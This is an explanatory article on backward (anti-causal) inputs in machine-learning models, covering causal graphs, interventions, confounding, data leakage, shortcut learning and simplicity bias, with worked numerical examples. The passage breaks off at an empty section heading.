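# Inputs that are effects of what a model predicts: how they mislead learners and how to detect them

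## Prediction, cause and intervention

A machine-learning model predicts one quantity, the target, from other quantities, its inputs. Its predictions can be accurate as long as the inputs vary with the target, even if they don't cause it. Some inputs are effects of the target, as a thermometer reading is an effect of room temperature, and others share a cause with it. A model that uses either kind can predict very well and still mislead anyone who tries to change the target by changing the input. Its predictions can also fail when conditions change.

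The usual example is the stork. European countries with more storks have more births. The correlation is 0.62 in figures that Matthews published in 2000, and Priceonomics explains that there would be only a 1 in 125 chance of a correlation at least that strong if the two numbers were unrelated. The number of storks is therefore a usable predictor of births, but adding storks would not raise the birth rate. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, imagine politicians asking whether it would, a question that a good predictor is not enough to answer. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, point out that a government that treated the predictor as policy advice would import storks. The figures count births per country, not per head, and Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational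 data*, suggest land area as the likely common cause, since a large country has room for more storks and more people.

Two questions are easy to confuse: what birth figure to expect in a country with a given number of storks, and what the figure would become if somebody changed that number. The answers sometimes agree, but Stith and colleagues stress that, without further assumptions, observational data cannot show whether they do.

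### Inputs, targets and data

A model learns from training data, a list of examples that each pair some inputs with the correct value of the target. In the stork case, each country is one example. The standard assumption, which Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, states at the outset, is that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the average loss over the examples as small as possible. The loss measures how wrong the output is on one example.

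Developers check a trained model by scoring it on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. A good score shows that the model has not merely memorised its examples, but the model may still fail on data from a different source. A difference between the training data and the data a model is used on is called distribution shift. A new hospital, year or camera can cause it, and so can a deliberate act. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) notes that a statistical model's predictions are accurate only under identical experimental conditions, and it therefore counts an intervention among the things that change the distribution and can make predictions arbitrarily bad. If someone shipped ten thousand storks to Denmark, for example, the Danish pair of numbers would no longer come from the process that produced the training data.

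This procedure makes no reference to causes. Training gives a model an estimate of how the target is distributed given the inputs, and Cho (2024) notes in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* that many different underlying processes can produce exactly the same conditional distribution. We need a notation for those processes to tell them apart on paper.

### Causal graphs and structural equations

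A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The stork graph has two arrows, one from land area to storks and one from land area to births. Leaving out an arrow between storks and births amounts to claiming that neither number affects the other.

Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables are in the graph. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of citrus fruit, which protected sailors from scurvy because it contains vitamin C. A graph that includes vitamin C has arrows from fruit to vitamin C and from vitamin C to scurvy. Leaving vitamin C out gives a coarser but still correct graph, with a single arrow from fruit to scurvy. Causation can also run in a loop. For example, warming melts sea ice, and with less ice to reflect sunlight, the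 planet warms further. The graphs below have no loops.

An arrow shows that one variable affects another, but not by how much. Structural equations supply that information. Each variable has one equation, which computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything the graph leaves out. These equations are assignments, like lines in a computer program. In algebra, Y = X + noise is equivalent to X = Y − noise. As an assignment, Y = X + noise means that X causes Y, and rearranging it would reverse the causal direction. Cho illustrates this with a book on a desk. The force of a push and the friction of the desk determine where the book ends up, but moving the book does not change the force of a later push.

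This one-way reading has to be added separately, because probabilities do not determine the direction. Bayes' rule converts the probability of an effect given its cause into the probability of the cause given its effect, so reversing the arrow in a purely probabilistic diagram of two variables leaves every probability unchanged. An arrow in a causal graph also describes what happens when someone intervenes.

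### Seeing a value and setting it

Conditioning on Z = z means looking only at the cases in which the variable Z happens to equal the value z. P(Y | Z = z) denotes the distribution of Y in those cases. Intervening, written do(Z = z), means making Z equal z in every case, whatever its usual causes would have produced. The distribution of Y is then P(Y | do(Z = z)). As Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) explain in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, intervening changes the system itself, whereas conditioning only narrows our focus to a subset of cases.

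To compute the effect of setting Z to z, we replace the equation for Z with Z = z, leave the other equations unchanged, and compute the remaining variables as before. In the graph, this means erasing all arrows into Z and keeping those out of it. Pearl and colleagues apply the procedure to ice cream sales and violent crime, which both rise in hot weather, so the graph has an arrow from temperature to each. Shutting every ice cream shop sets sales to zero and erases the arrow from temperature to sales. Nothing then connects sales to crime, so closing the shops doesn't change the crime rate, which still depends on temperature. If we instead only observed days when sales were low, we would find less crime, because those days are mostly cold.

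This notation lets us define "cause" exactly. In Mooij and colleagues' definition, X causes Y if, for at least one pair of values, setting X to one gives a different distribution of Y than setting it to the other.

Even when an input is a cause of the outcome, observing it at some value and setting it to that value can give different distributions of outcomes. Stith and colleagues describe doctors who give an intensive treatment only to high-risk patients. Treated patients were already in danger, so their observed outcomes may well look poor. Under do(treatment), low-risk patients receive it too, which changes the distribution of outcomes even though the treatment's effect on each patient is the same.

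All this assumes that an intervention directly changes only its own variable. Real interventions often have side effects. For example, Pearl and colleagues mention that forcing a drug on someone with religious objections might affect recovery differently than simply assigning it. The graph needs to include such side effects as well.

### Three ways to correlate without causing

An input Z may correlate with a target Y because Z causes Y, but three other arrangements produce a correlation without Z influencing Y.

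The causation may run backwards, from Y to Z. Mean temperature at a weather station predicts the station's altitude well because air is colder higher up. *Assumptions for Causal Inference*, a textbook chapter by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, describes two thought experiments that test the direction. Raising a city would lower its temperature, but warming the city with a giant heating system would not change its altitude. A model that predicts altitude from temperature therefore infers a cause from its effect, which Schölkopf and colleagues call anticausal prediction.

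Or Y and Z may have a common cause, which statisticians call a confounder. Children who sleep with a light on are more often short-sighted. According to *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017), this is because short-sighted parents tend to have short-sighted children and are also more likely to put up night lights, not because the light causes short-sightedness. The strength of a correlation does not show whether it comes from a confounder. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) describes two genes that correlate equally well with a trait. Knocking out the first reduces the trait because that gene is a direct cause, but knocking out the second does not change it, because that gene only shares a cause with the trait.

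The remaining arrangement is selection on a common effect, which arises from how the data were collected. If two unrelated variables both affect a third, and the data include only cases with a certain value of that third variable, the first two become correlated within the data. Mooij and colleagues give the example of a mechanic who sees only cars that will not start. Suppose that one car in ten has an empty battery, one in ten has a broken starter motor, the two faults are independent, and either one is enough to stop the car from starting. Over all cars, the state of the battery does not help predict the state of the starter. In the workshop, however, every car with a charged battery must have a broken starter, while among cars with an empty battery the share of broken starters is still one in ten. A model trained on the workshop's records would therefore predict starters from batteries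 rather well, but charging a battery would not change the state of the starter.

Small samples can also produce a correlation by chance. A chance correlation shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, whereas the other three kinds persist however much data of the same sort one collects. In practice the kinds also mix, and an input may both cause the target and share a cause with it.

### A three-variable example

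A small artificial system makes these differences exact, and it will return in later sections. It has three variables, each with mean zero:

- X is random, with variance 1.
- Y = X + noise of variance 1.
- Z = Y + noise of variance 0.25.

The graph is a chain in which X causes Y and Y causes Z. All the noise is independent and Gaussian (it follows the bell curve). For example, X could be the temperature outdoors, Y the temperature in a room and Z the reading of a slightly unreliable thermometer on the wall, each expressed as a difference from its average. The room's temperature depends on the outdoor temperature, with noise from sunshine and cooking, and the thermometer's reading depends on the room's temperature.

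The target Y, the room temperature, has a variance of 2, which is the sum of the variance due to X, the weather, and the variance of Y's own noise. The thermometer reading Z has a variance of 2.25. Y has a correlation of 0.71 with its cause X and 0.94 with its effect Z, so the thermometer predicts the room temperature better than the weather does.

The table compares observing that a variable equals 3 with setting it to 3. Each cell gives a variable's mean, with its variance in brackets.

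| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| No observation, no intervention | 0 (1) | 0 (2) | 0 (2.25) |
| See X = 3 | 3 | 3 (1) | 3 (1.25) |
| do(X = 3) | 3 | 3 (1) | 3 (1.25) |
| See Y = 3 | 1.5 (0.5) | 3 | 3 (0.25) |
| do(Y = 3) | 0 (1) | 3 | 3 (0.25) |
| See Z = 3 | 1.33 (0.56) | 2.67 (0.22) | 3 |
| do(Z = 3) | 0 (1) | 0 (2) | 3 |

Observing that X has a certain value and setting X to that value lead to the same predictions for Y and Z. X has no causes within the system, so intervening on it removes no arrows, and the change passes to Y and then to Z.

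For Y, observing a value and setting it have different implications for X. Seeing Y = 3 raises the expected value of X to 1.5, because a warm room is evidence of warm weather. Turning on a heater until Y = 3 replaces the equation for Y, so the room's temperature no longer depends on the weather and the mean of X stays at 0. The equation for Z still holds and takes Y as its input, so the thermometer rises to 3, as it would on a warm day.

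The best estimate of the room temperature Y after seeing a thermometer reading Z = z is the covariance of Y and Z divided by the variance of Z, times z, or (2 / 2.25)z. For a reading of 3, the estimate is 2.67. It is a little under 3 because part of an unusually high reading is probably the thermometer's own error. The reading reduces the variance of Y from 2 to 0.22. But if someone warms the thermometer with a thumb until it shows 3, the equation for Z no longer applies and those for X and Y don't change, so the room temperature still has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2.

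## What a backward input is and what it is confused with

The thermometer in the three-variable example is a backward input. A model that uses it estimates the room temperature from something that the room temperature produced. Research papers usually call such an input an anti-causal feature. In general, Z is a backward input for a model with target Y if all of the following hold:

- For at least one pair of values, setting Y to one rather than the other would change the distribution of Z.
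- Setting Z would leave the distribution of Y as it was.
- The model relies on Z, meaning that its output changes when Z changes and the other inputs stay fixed.

The effect may be indirect. If someone copies the thermometer reading into a logbook, the entry is also an effect of the room temperature. The second condition matters only when two quantities affect each other. In a graph without loops, it follows from the first, because no variable can be both a cause and an effect of another. The third condition depends on the model. A thermometer reading that the model ignores is still an effect of the temperature, but it is not a backward input.

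### Four questions about one input

When somebody calls an input "predictive" or "spurious", it is often unclear which of these questions they are answering:

1. Is the input informative? It is if knowing it improves predictions of the target, which anyone can check on held-out data.
2. Does the model rely on it? Only tests on the trained model can measure that.
3. Does it cause the target? This asks what an intervention in the world would do.
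4. Will its link to the target hold in use? That depends on where and how people use the model.

A model can ignore an informative input. If the data contain the thermometer reading in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the two columns carry the same information, so a model can put all its weight on one of them. A model can also rely on an input that is useless on its own. Suppose the thermometer's error depends entirely on its battery, and a voltmeter lets us compute that error exactly. The error is uncorrelated with the room temperature, but subtracting it from the reading gives exactly the room temperature, so a model with both inputs relies heavily on the voltmeter. *cc-Shapley* (2026), a paper on measuring the importance of inputs, calls such an input a suppressor because it contributes only by cancelling noise in other inputs.

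Two inputs can be equally informative about a target even if only one of them causes it. For example, two genes can correlate equally well with a trait that only one of them affects. Whether an input is a cause also depends on the target. Moving a barometer's needle does not change the weather, but Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt point out in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) that seeing the needle may well cause someone to pack an umbrella.

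Knowing the causal direction between an input and the target is not enough to tell whether their relationship will last. In the three-variable example, a model that uses only the thermometer estimates a room temperature of 2.67 when the thermometer reads 3. If a heater holds the room at 3, this model is close on average, while a model that uses only the weather, which is a cause, gives an average estimate of 0. If someone instead warms the thermometer with a thumb until it reads 3, the thermometer model is too high by 2.67 on average, and the weather model works as before. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses a similar chain, A → B → C, to warn that predicting B from C is unreliable when someone intervenes on B. The thermometer example suggests otherwise, because C still follows B when someone sets B, whereas the prediction fails when someone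 sets C.

Some backward inputs have very stable links to their targets. Horvath's epigenetic clock is a model that estimates age from methylation, a chemical marking of DNA. Age is elapsed time, and molecules do not produce time, so Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* that age more plausibly affects methylation than the reverse. The clock still predicts age very well in many groups outside its training data, though it does worse for some ethnic groups that those data did not cover.

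A link can also change while the process behind it stays the same. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives the example of judging from a text whether its writer's opinion is positive, where the opinion produces the words. Suppose 40% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones contain the word "superb". If half of all reviews are positive, a review containing that word has an 80% chance of being positive. On a site where only one review in ten is positive, the chance falls to 31%, even though reviewers choose their words in the same way.

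Asking whether a link "generalises" therefore makes little sense without naming the data it should generalise to. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, find that researchers rarely name this data, and note that no correlation would hold in every possible dataset.

### Confounded inputs

In an example from Bell and Wang, night-time light predicts the tides fairly well because the moon's phase drives both. Light is therefore a confounded input. Only changing the target can distinguish it from a backward input, since changing either kind of input leaves the target as it was. Heating a room changes the thermometer's reading, which is a backward input, but holding back the tide with a barrier does not change how bright the night is.

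An input can be an effect of what a model predicts and also share a cause with it. For example, lung cancer causes coughing, and smoking causes both.

Confounding does not always matter for prediction. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) describes a feature of brain structure that changes with age but is unrelated to Parkinson's disease. Because older people are more likely to have the disease, the feature helps to predict it. That may be enough for someone who only wants predictions, as long as the model is used on patients with a similar spread of ages, but even then the feature would mislead someone who wants to learn about the disease.

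The usual terms don't describe backward inputs well. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), another survey, defines a spurious correlation as one that arises by coincidence or from an outside variable, and Bell and Wang likewise mention chance and a third variable. A backward input fits neither description, because the target causes it. Many machine-learning papers also use "confounder" for the misleading input itself, though *Navigating Shortcuts* recommends keeping the word for the common cause.

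### Data leakage

Kaufman and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, define leakage as the introduction of information about the target that should not legitimately be available to the modeller. Their remedy is to manage data with discipline and strictly separate learning from predicting. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) summarises their account as the use of information that would not legitimately be available when the model makes its prediction. This information can enter through an input or through the choice of examples. The definition does not mention causal direction, so an input can be backward, a leak, or both.

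A symptom is a backward input that is not a leak. Pneumonia causes a cough, and suppressing the cough does not cure the pneumonia. But the doctor hears the cough before making a diagnosis, so a diagnostic model may use it. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) make the general point in *Medical Data Mining* that an association need not be causal to be legitimate.

The number of days off work is a backward input to a model that predicts sickness, and a simple example of a leak. When a prediction would be useful, the person has not yet missed those days. Researchers had the same problem when predicting which companies would buy IBM products. They had each company's purchase history up to the right date, but only the current version of its website, and companies that had already bought Websphere often named it on their sites. The researchers deleted the obvious words by hand, but could not rule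 out that subtler traces remained.

Data preparation can even create a backward input. For a 2008 contest on detecting hospital-acquired pneumonia, the organisers deleted the pneumonia codes from patients' records. Patients with no other recorded condition were left with blank diagnosis fields, so a blank became a sign of pneumonia. Rosset and colleagues estimate that this trace alone was worth an AUC of 0.84, while the runner-up's whole entry scored 0.83. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

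Leaks without a backward input often come from how people split the data. The Human Connectome Project, a collection of brain scans, includes twins and siblings, whose brain connections resemble each other and whose behavioural scores probably do too. If one sibling is in the training data and another is in the test data, the model can partly copy the answer. When Sasse and colleagues kept families together, accuracy was lower overall. *Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports* (2026) reports an extreme case. A ship's port, berth and mooring date together almost identify its turnaround time, and after a random split, 97% of the test cases had a combination that also appeared in the training data.

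Sometimes we need to know a column's history to tell whether it is a backward input. In a 2008 breast cancer contest, 36% of the patients with identity numbers below 20,000 had cancer, compared with less than 2% in the two higher ranges. Rosset and colleagues argue that the number is a leak if patients were put into a group because they had cancer, which seems to have happened here. The organisers later said they had combined data from different time periods to get more positive examples. But if the numbers had only reflected regions with different cancer rates, a model for those regions could have used them legitimately.

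The same team's general safeguard is to use only inputs known at the moment of prediction and an outcome that occurs afterwards. An outcome that does not exist yet cannot have caused the inputs, so the rule also excludes backward inputs. Chalupka and colleagues assume the same order for that reason. In diagnosis, however, the disease comes first and only its confirmation comes later. A cough recorded on Monday precedes Wednesday's test result, but it is still an effect of the disease. Timing is also a problem for sepsis alerts that respond to treatment already under way and for models that use diagnostic codes entered after the event.

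Other definitions of leakage cover different cases. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards, describes leakage as a spurious relationship that arises as an artifact of modelling or of how data are collected, sampled or processed. Days off work do not obviously fit this description, since illness really does keep people at home, although *REFORMS* also warns against proxies for the outcome. *bioLeak* (2026) treats a later laboratory measurement as "look-ahead" leakage and reserves "target leakage" for inputs that carry direct information about how the outcome is defined.

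### Shortcuts

In everyday use, a shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and fails elsewhere, but *Navigating Shortcuts* defines it by the developer's intention. The developer's task determines which inputs are relevant. A correlation between any other input and the target is spurious, and a shortcut appears when the model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The correlation may exist in the world, as when waterbirds mostly appear against water, or come from sampling, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the water would be relevant and any correlation between the bird's own features and the target would be spurious.

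Few machine-learning papers on spurious correlations define them causally. Of the 287 that Bell and Wang classified, 126 relied on whether a correlation generalises, 104 on whether it is relevant to the task, and only 12 on a causal notion. A paper could count in more than one group.

A developer's aims can change whether an input is a shortcut, but not which way causation runs. Researchers named reliance on shortcuts after Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioner's face, and failed when he couldn't see it. The questioner's expression presumably depended on the right answer, so it was both a backward input and a shortcut.

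The table uses the everyday meaning of "shortcut".

| Input and target | Main link to the target | Leak? | Shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough, to diagnose pneumonia | Effect | No | No |
| Days off work, to predict illness | Effect | Yes | Yes |
| Night-time light, to predict tides | Common cause | No | No |
| Water in the background, to recognise waterbirds | Common cause | No | Yes |
| Brain scans with siblings on both sides of the split, to predict behavioural scores | Probably a cause | Yes | Yes |

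### Hard cases

Autism screening shows how easy it is to mistake the causal direction between an input and the label. In *Label leakage unmasked*, Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026) audited two public datasets on which earlier studies had reported accuracies above 95%. In the first, ten questionnaire answers about each of 1,054 toddlers add up to a score, and the label is positive if the score exceeds 3. All 728 toddlers who scored above 3 had a positive label, and the other 326 had a negative one. In the second dataset, which covers 6,075 older children and adults, all 1,804 positives scored at least 6, but so did 1,076 negatives. On the merged data, the best models reached an AUC of 1.000 with the score as an input, 0.946 with the answers but not the score, and 0.766 with demographic information alone.

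Ben Ammar and Karamti define label leakage as predictors containing information derived from the target or "causally downstream" of it, and they count the questionnaire answers as an instance. But at least in the toddler data, the answers determine the score, which determines the label. Changing enough answers changes the label, but overwriting the label in the file does not change the answers. The answers are therefore upstream of the label and are not backward inputs. Sasse and colleagues' term "feature-to-target leakage" fits better, because it covers targets constructed from the inputs.

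If the target is the fact of having scored above 3, the answers constitute the label rather than cause it, but they are still not effects of it. Chalupka and colleagues draw this distinction for images, where pixels constitute an image's features rather than cause them, because nobody can change the features without changing the pixels.

The audit's practical complaint is still sound. The label comes from a screening rule, not a diagnosis, so a perfect AUC shows only that the model can reproduce a sum and a cut-off. If the target were autism itself, answers about a child's behaviour would be effects of the target but still legitimate inputs, because screening questionnaires work by using such effects to detect autism. Even the AUC of 0.766 needs careful interpretation. About 69% of the toddlers had a positive label, compared with about 30% of the others, so a model can do fairly well by using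 age to infer which dataset a record came from.

A measurement is an effect of the quantity it measures, so it is clearly a backward input when that quantity is the target. But the target column in the training data is often another measurement. If the column contains readings from a second thermometer, warming that thermometer with a thumb does not change the first one's reading. Room temperature affects both readings, so the first is a confounded input for the second. Sasse and colleagues describe radiologists who label images as diseased or healthy and also note the size and position of any abnormality. Those notes are effects of the disease, but they also share a cause with the label, the radiologist's examination. They are a leak whether the target is the disease or the label, because nobody will have written them when the model is in use.

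When two variables affect each other, whether one is a backward input for predicting the other depends on the dates they refer to. Excess weight raises the risk of type 2 diabetes, and untreated diabetes can make people lose weight. If the variables are simply "weight" and "diabetes", setting either one changes the other, so weight fails the second condition and is not a backward input, even though part of the correlation comes from diabetes affecting weight. Dating the variables removes the loop. Weight at 50 can contribute to diabetes that begins at 55, which can then affect weight at 60. The relevant date is when the disease began, not when a doctor diagnosed it. A model that predicts a diagnosis at 55 from weight at 54 may be using an effect of a disease that began at 53.

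## Why training favours an effect and why test scores hide it

Training rewards accuracy, and an effect can carry information that the target's causes lack. In the three-variable example, the weather X accounts for only half the variance in the room temperature Y, so a model that uses only X has a mean squared error of at least 1. The thermometer Z rises with the room temperature whatever the source of the heat, so a model that uses Z can do better.

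### The best weights

X and Z are both estimates of Y. X misses it by noise with a variance of 1 and Z by noise with a variance of 0.25, and the two errors are independent. Let the model's output be (1 − w)X + wZ. (The weights should add up to 1, because any other total would leave an avoidable error proportional to X.) The model's error is then

(1 − w) × (noise in Y) − w × (noise in Z),

and its mean square is (1 − w)² + 0.25w². This is smallest at w = 0.8, so the best predictor is 0.2X + 0.8Z. Its mean squared error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, compared with 1.0 for X alone. Because everything is Gaussian, no non-linear formula does better.

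For other amounts of noise, the same calculation gives

weight on Z = var(noise in Y) / (var(noise in Y) + var(noise in Z)).

A model therefore gives more weight to a clean effect than to a noisy cause. If the thermometer were much worse, with a noise variance of 4, the weights would be reversed, with 0.8 on the weather and 0.2 on the thermometer. *Invariant Risk Minimization* by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) uses the same chain. The noise in the effect, Z, has a variance of 1, and the noise in the outcome, Y, has a variance of 10 in one dataset and 20 in another. The best weights on Z are 0.91 and 0.95, so a model trained on the pooled data relies almost entirely on the effect.

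### The Markov blanket

In larger graphs, the best set of inputs is usually the target's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once a model has all of these, no other variable in the graph improves its predictions. *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2018) describes the blanket as the theoretically optimal set of inputs for classification. In the paper's example, the blanket of lung cancer contains its causes, smoking and genetics, its effects, coughing and fatigue, and allergy, which also causes coughing.

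Like the voltmeter on the thermometer's battery, allergy does not help to predict the target by itself, but it helps us interpret an effect. A cough is weaker evidence of cancer in someone with an allergy, because the allergy may explain the cough. A logbook of copied thermometer readings, by contrast, is outside the target's Markov blanket, because it adds nothing for a model that already has the readings.

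One assumption behind this result is faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data follows from the graph, not from influences that happen to cancel out. Under faithfulness, according to *Causality-based Feature Selection* (2019), the blanket is unique. It is not unique if the data contain the thermometer reading in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Yu and colleagues also define causal sufficiency, the assumption that the data include every common cause of two or more variables. When a common cause is missing, confounded inputs can become useful. For example, if land area is the only link between storks and births, the number of storks helps to predict births when land area is missing from the data, but should add nothing once the model has land area.

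Even a perfect method of choosing inputs for prediction would keep the target's direct effects, because leaving them out makes predictions worse as long as the data keep coming from the same source.

### Breaking the link

Now suppose that someone mixes up the thermometer records, so that each day's room temperature is paired with a reading from some other, random day. Z still has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2.25, but it is independent of X and Y. The model still computes 0.2X + 0.8Z, and its error is

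0.8X + (noise in Y) − 0.8Z.

These three parts are independent, so the mean squared error is 0.64 + 1 + 0.64 × 2.25 = 3.08. We would get a lower error, 2.0, by ignoring every input and always guessing the average temperature. The model does worse because its prediction depends on a number that has nothing to do with the room.

The table shows the mean squared error of four models. None of them is retrained after the link breaks.

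| Model | Link intact | Link broken | Broken in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the average | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| X alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Z alone (0.89Z) | 0.22 | 3.78 | 0.29 |
| Both (0.2X + 0.8Z) | 0.20 | 3.08 | 0.26 |

Checking the inputs one at a time would not reveal the problem, because the readings have the same average and spread as before. Only their relationship with the other variables has changed. The model's errors would reveal it, but to compute them we need the true room temperature, which we usually don't have when we need a prediction.

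### Why average scores look good

If the link is intact in the training data, it is also intact in held-out data from the same source. The model that uses both the weather and the thermometer therefore has a test error of 0.2, compared with 1.0 for the model that uses only the weather. A developer who chooses by test error will choose the model that uses the thermometer.

Including some broken cases in the test data changes little. If the link is broken in 2% of cases, the average error is 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 3.08, or about 0.26. This is still far below the error of the model that uses only the weather, although the error in the broken cases is fifteen times as large as in the others. If a share p of the cases is broken, the average error is 0.2 + 2.88p, which reaches the weather-only model's 1.0 when p is about 28%. This threshold depends on how the link breaks. With a thermometer stuck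 at 10, for example, it would be only about 1.2%.

Including a few broken cases in the training data does not fix the model either. If 2% of the training data are broken in the same way as the test data, the best linear predictor is about 0.26X + 0.76Z. Its error in the broken cases is 2.85, barely lower than before. Training minimises the average loss, and the thermometer is still an excellent predictor in the other 98% of examples.

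The test score also doesn't show whether the inputs are causes or effects of the target. In *Causal vs. Anticausal merging of predictors*, Garrido Mejia, Blöbaum and colleagues (2024) built one classifier on the assumption that two inputs cause a yes-or-no target and another on the assumption that the target causes the inputs. When both classifiers used the same full set of averages, variances and covariances, their decision boundaries had the same slope. The researchers conclude that both would work equally well on test data from the training distribution.

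Real datasets show similar gaps between average and worst-case performance. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, report how ordinarily trained models do on average and in the group of cases where they do worst:

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 88.6% | 41.7% |
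| CelebA (hair colour in portraits) | 95.0% | 57.6% |
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence contradicts another) | 81.0% | 66.4% |
| GRACE (heart patients) | 95.1% | 93.3% |

These figures do not isolate backward inputs. The background of a bird picture is a confounded input, and a model may do badly on a group because that group is rare. MultiNLI probably does contain a backward input. Its annotators wrote the second sentence of each pair to fit a prescribed label, so the label influenced their choice of words, and words such as "never" are associated with the label "contradiction". The small gap for the heart patients shows that a high average does not always hide a weak group.

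A better held-out score can even accompany worse behaviour, as researchers have seen in driving models whose validation scores improved while their driving deteriorated.

### More data from the same source

More data from the same source would not stop the model relying on the thermometer, because that reliance is not a sampling error. The estimated weight on Z is typically within about 0.04 of 0.8 with 100 training examples and within 0.004 with 10,000. The extra data only bring the model closer to a predictor that fails when the link breaks. Data from a second source, where readings and room temperatures are related differently, would be more informative.

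Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, also argues, in general terms, that ordinary training in a single environment does not separate causal inputs from spurious ones, and that collecting more observations does not answer questions about interventions. The paper also offers a theorem that any predictor using spurious features must do badly in some environment. The theorem is less convincing as a claim about effects, because its proof treats every input with a stable link to the target as causal. DNA methylation, for example, has a fairly stable link to age but does not cause it.

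### Neural networks prefer simple inputs

So far, the model has relied on the thermometer because that gives the best predictions. Neural networks may also rely on an input because it is easy to use, even if a better one is available. Researchers call this simplicity bias.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained four types of network on 50,000 images made of two halves. Each image had either a handwritten 0 and a photo of a car, or a handwritten 1 and a photo of a truck. Either half was enough to tell the two classes apart, but the digits were much simpler. All four types of network reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then shuffled one half at a time between images. Shuffling the photos did not change the networks' outputs, but shuffling the digits scrambled them. The photos were not too hard to learn, since a network trained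 on them alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

In another experiment, a single threshold on the simple input gave the right class only 95% of the time, while each of the other 49 inputs determined the class perfectly. The two classes alternated over seven bands of those inputs' values, so a network needed several thresholds to use them. The networks reached only about 95% accuracy on test data, and fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the simple input. The same networks reached 100% when trained without that input, so the preference for simplicity lowered even the ordinary test score. These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds more widely.

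One explanation is the order in which networks learn features. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified model initially learns a spurious feature faster if the feature is strong enough and agrees with the label often enough, and argues that the feature's influence then lasts throughout training. Similarly, in the three-variable example, suppose both weights start at zero and each step adjusts them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The first step then changes each weight in proportion to its input's covariance with Y. This covariance is 2 for the thermometer and 1 for the weather, so the thermometer's weight initially grows twice as fast.

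An effect is often a simpler input than the causes because it combines many influences in one number, as a thermometer reading combines the weather, sunshine and cooking. A network can copy that number much more easily than it can work out the combined result of all the causes. Sometimes, though, a cause is the simpler input.

The preference also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one bright pixel to pictures of handwritten digits, whose position revealed the digit. They trained networks on these pictures with either stochastic gradient descent, a standard optimiser, or Muon, a newer and faster one. When the pixel and the handwriting pointed to different digits, the network trained with gradient descent mostly followed the handwriting, while the one trained with Muon mostly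 followed the pixel. Gradient descent tends to learn the strongest feature first, whereas Muon learns several at once. Making the pixel brighter reversed gradient descent's advantage, because gradient descent then favoured the pixel.

Changes to training can counteract the bias, at least in simple settings. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) describes training networks in rounds, under constraints that pushed them towards features not yet used. On images that combined digits and photos, networks from later rounds contained substantially more information about the photos. But in language models, the thesis's methods for making networks learn different features did no better than combining networks trained from different random starting points.

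### When more data does change the input

Simplicity bias can lead a network to use a simple input until it has seen enough examples to learn a better one, so more data may sometimes help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will switch. They treat learning as compression and score each rule by the total number of bits needed to describe it and to correct its predictions on the training examples. The description has a fixed length, but the corrections take more bits as the number of examples grows. If a complex rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a simple one but saves half a bit of correction per example, its total is smaller after 20,000 examples.

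In one test of this, a network had to tell whether the handwritten digit in a picture was below or above 5. The digit's shape determined the answer. Its colour was a simple but less reliable clue. A watermark was a very reliable clue, but only for a network that had memorised many different patterns. Both clues could fail in new conditions.

When colour competed with shape, networks with little data used the colour and networks with more data used the shape, so more data made them more robust. When shape competed with the watermark, reliance on the shape peaked at an intermediate amount of data. Beyond that point, more data made the networks less robust because they learned the watermarks. Across all the variants, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

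More data can thus stop a model from relying on a surrogate input that is simple but predicts less well than the causes, but not on one that improves the best possible prediction, as the thermometer does. The experiment used artificial clues that were easy to separate, and Marty and colleagues expect networks to blend inputs more gradually in realistic tasks.

### Different models with the same score

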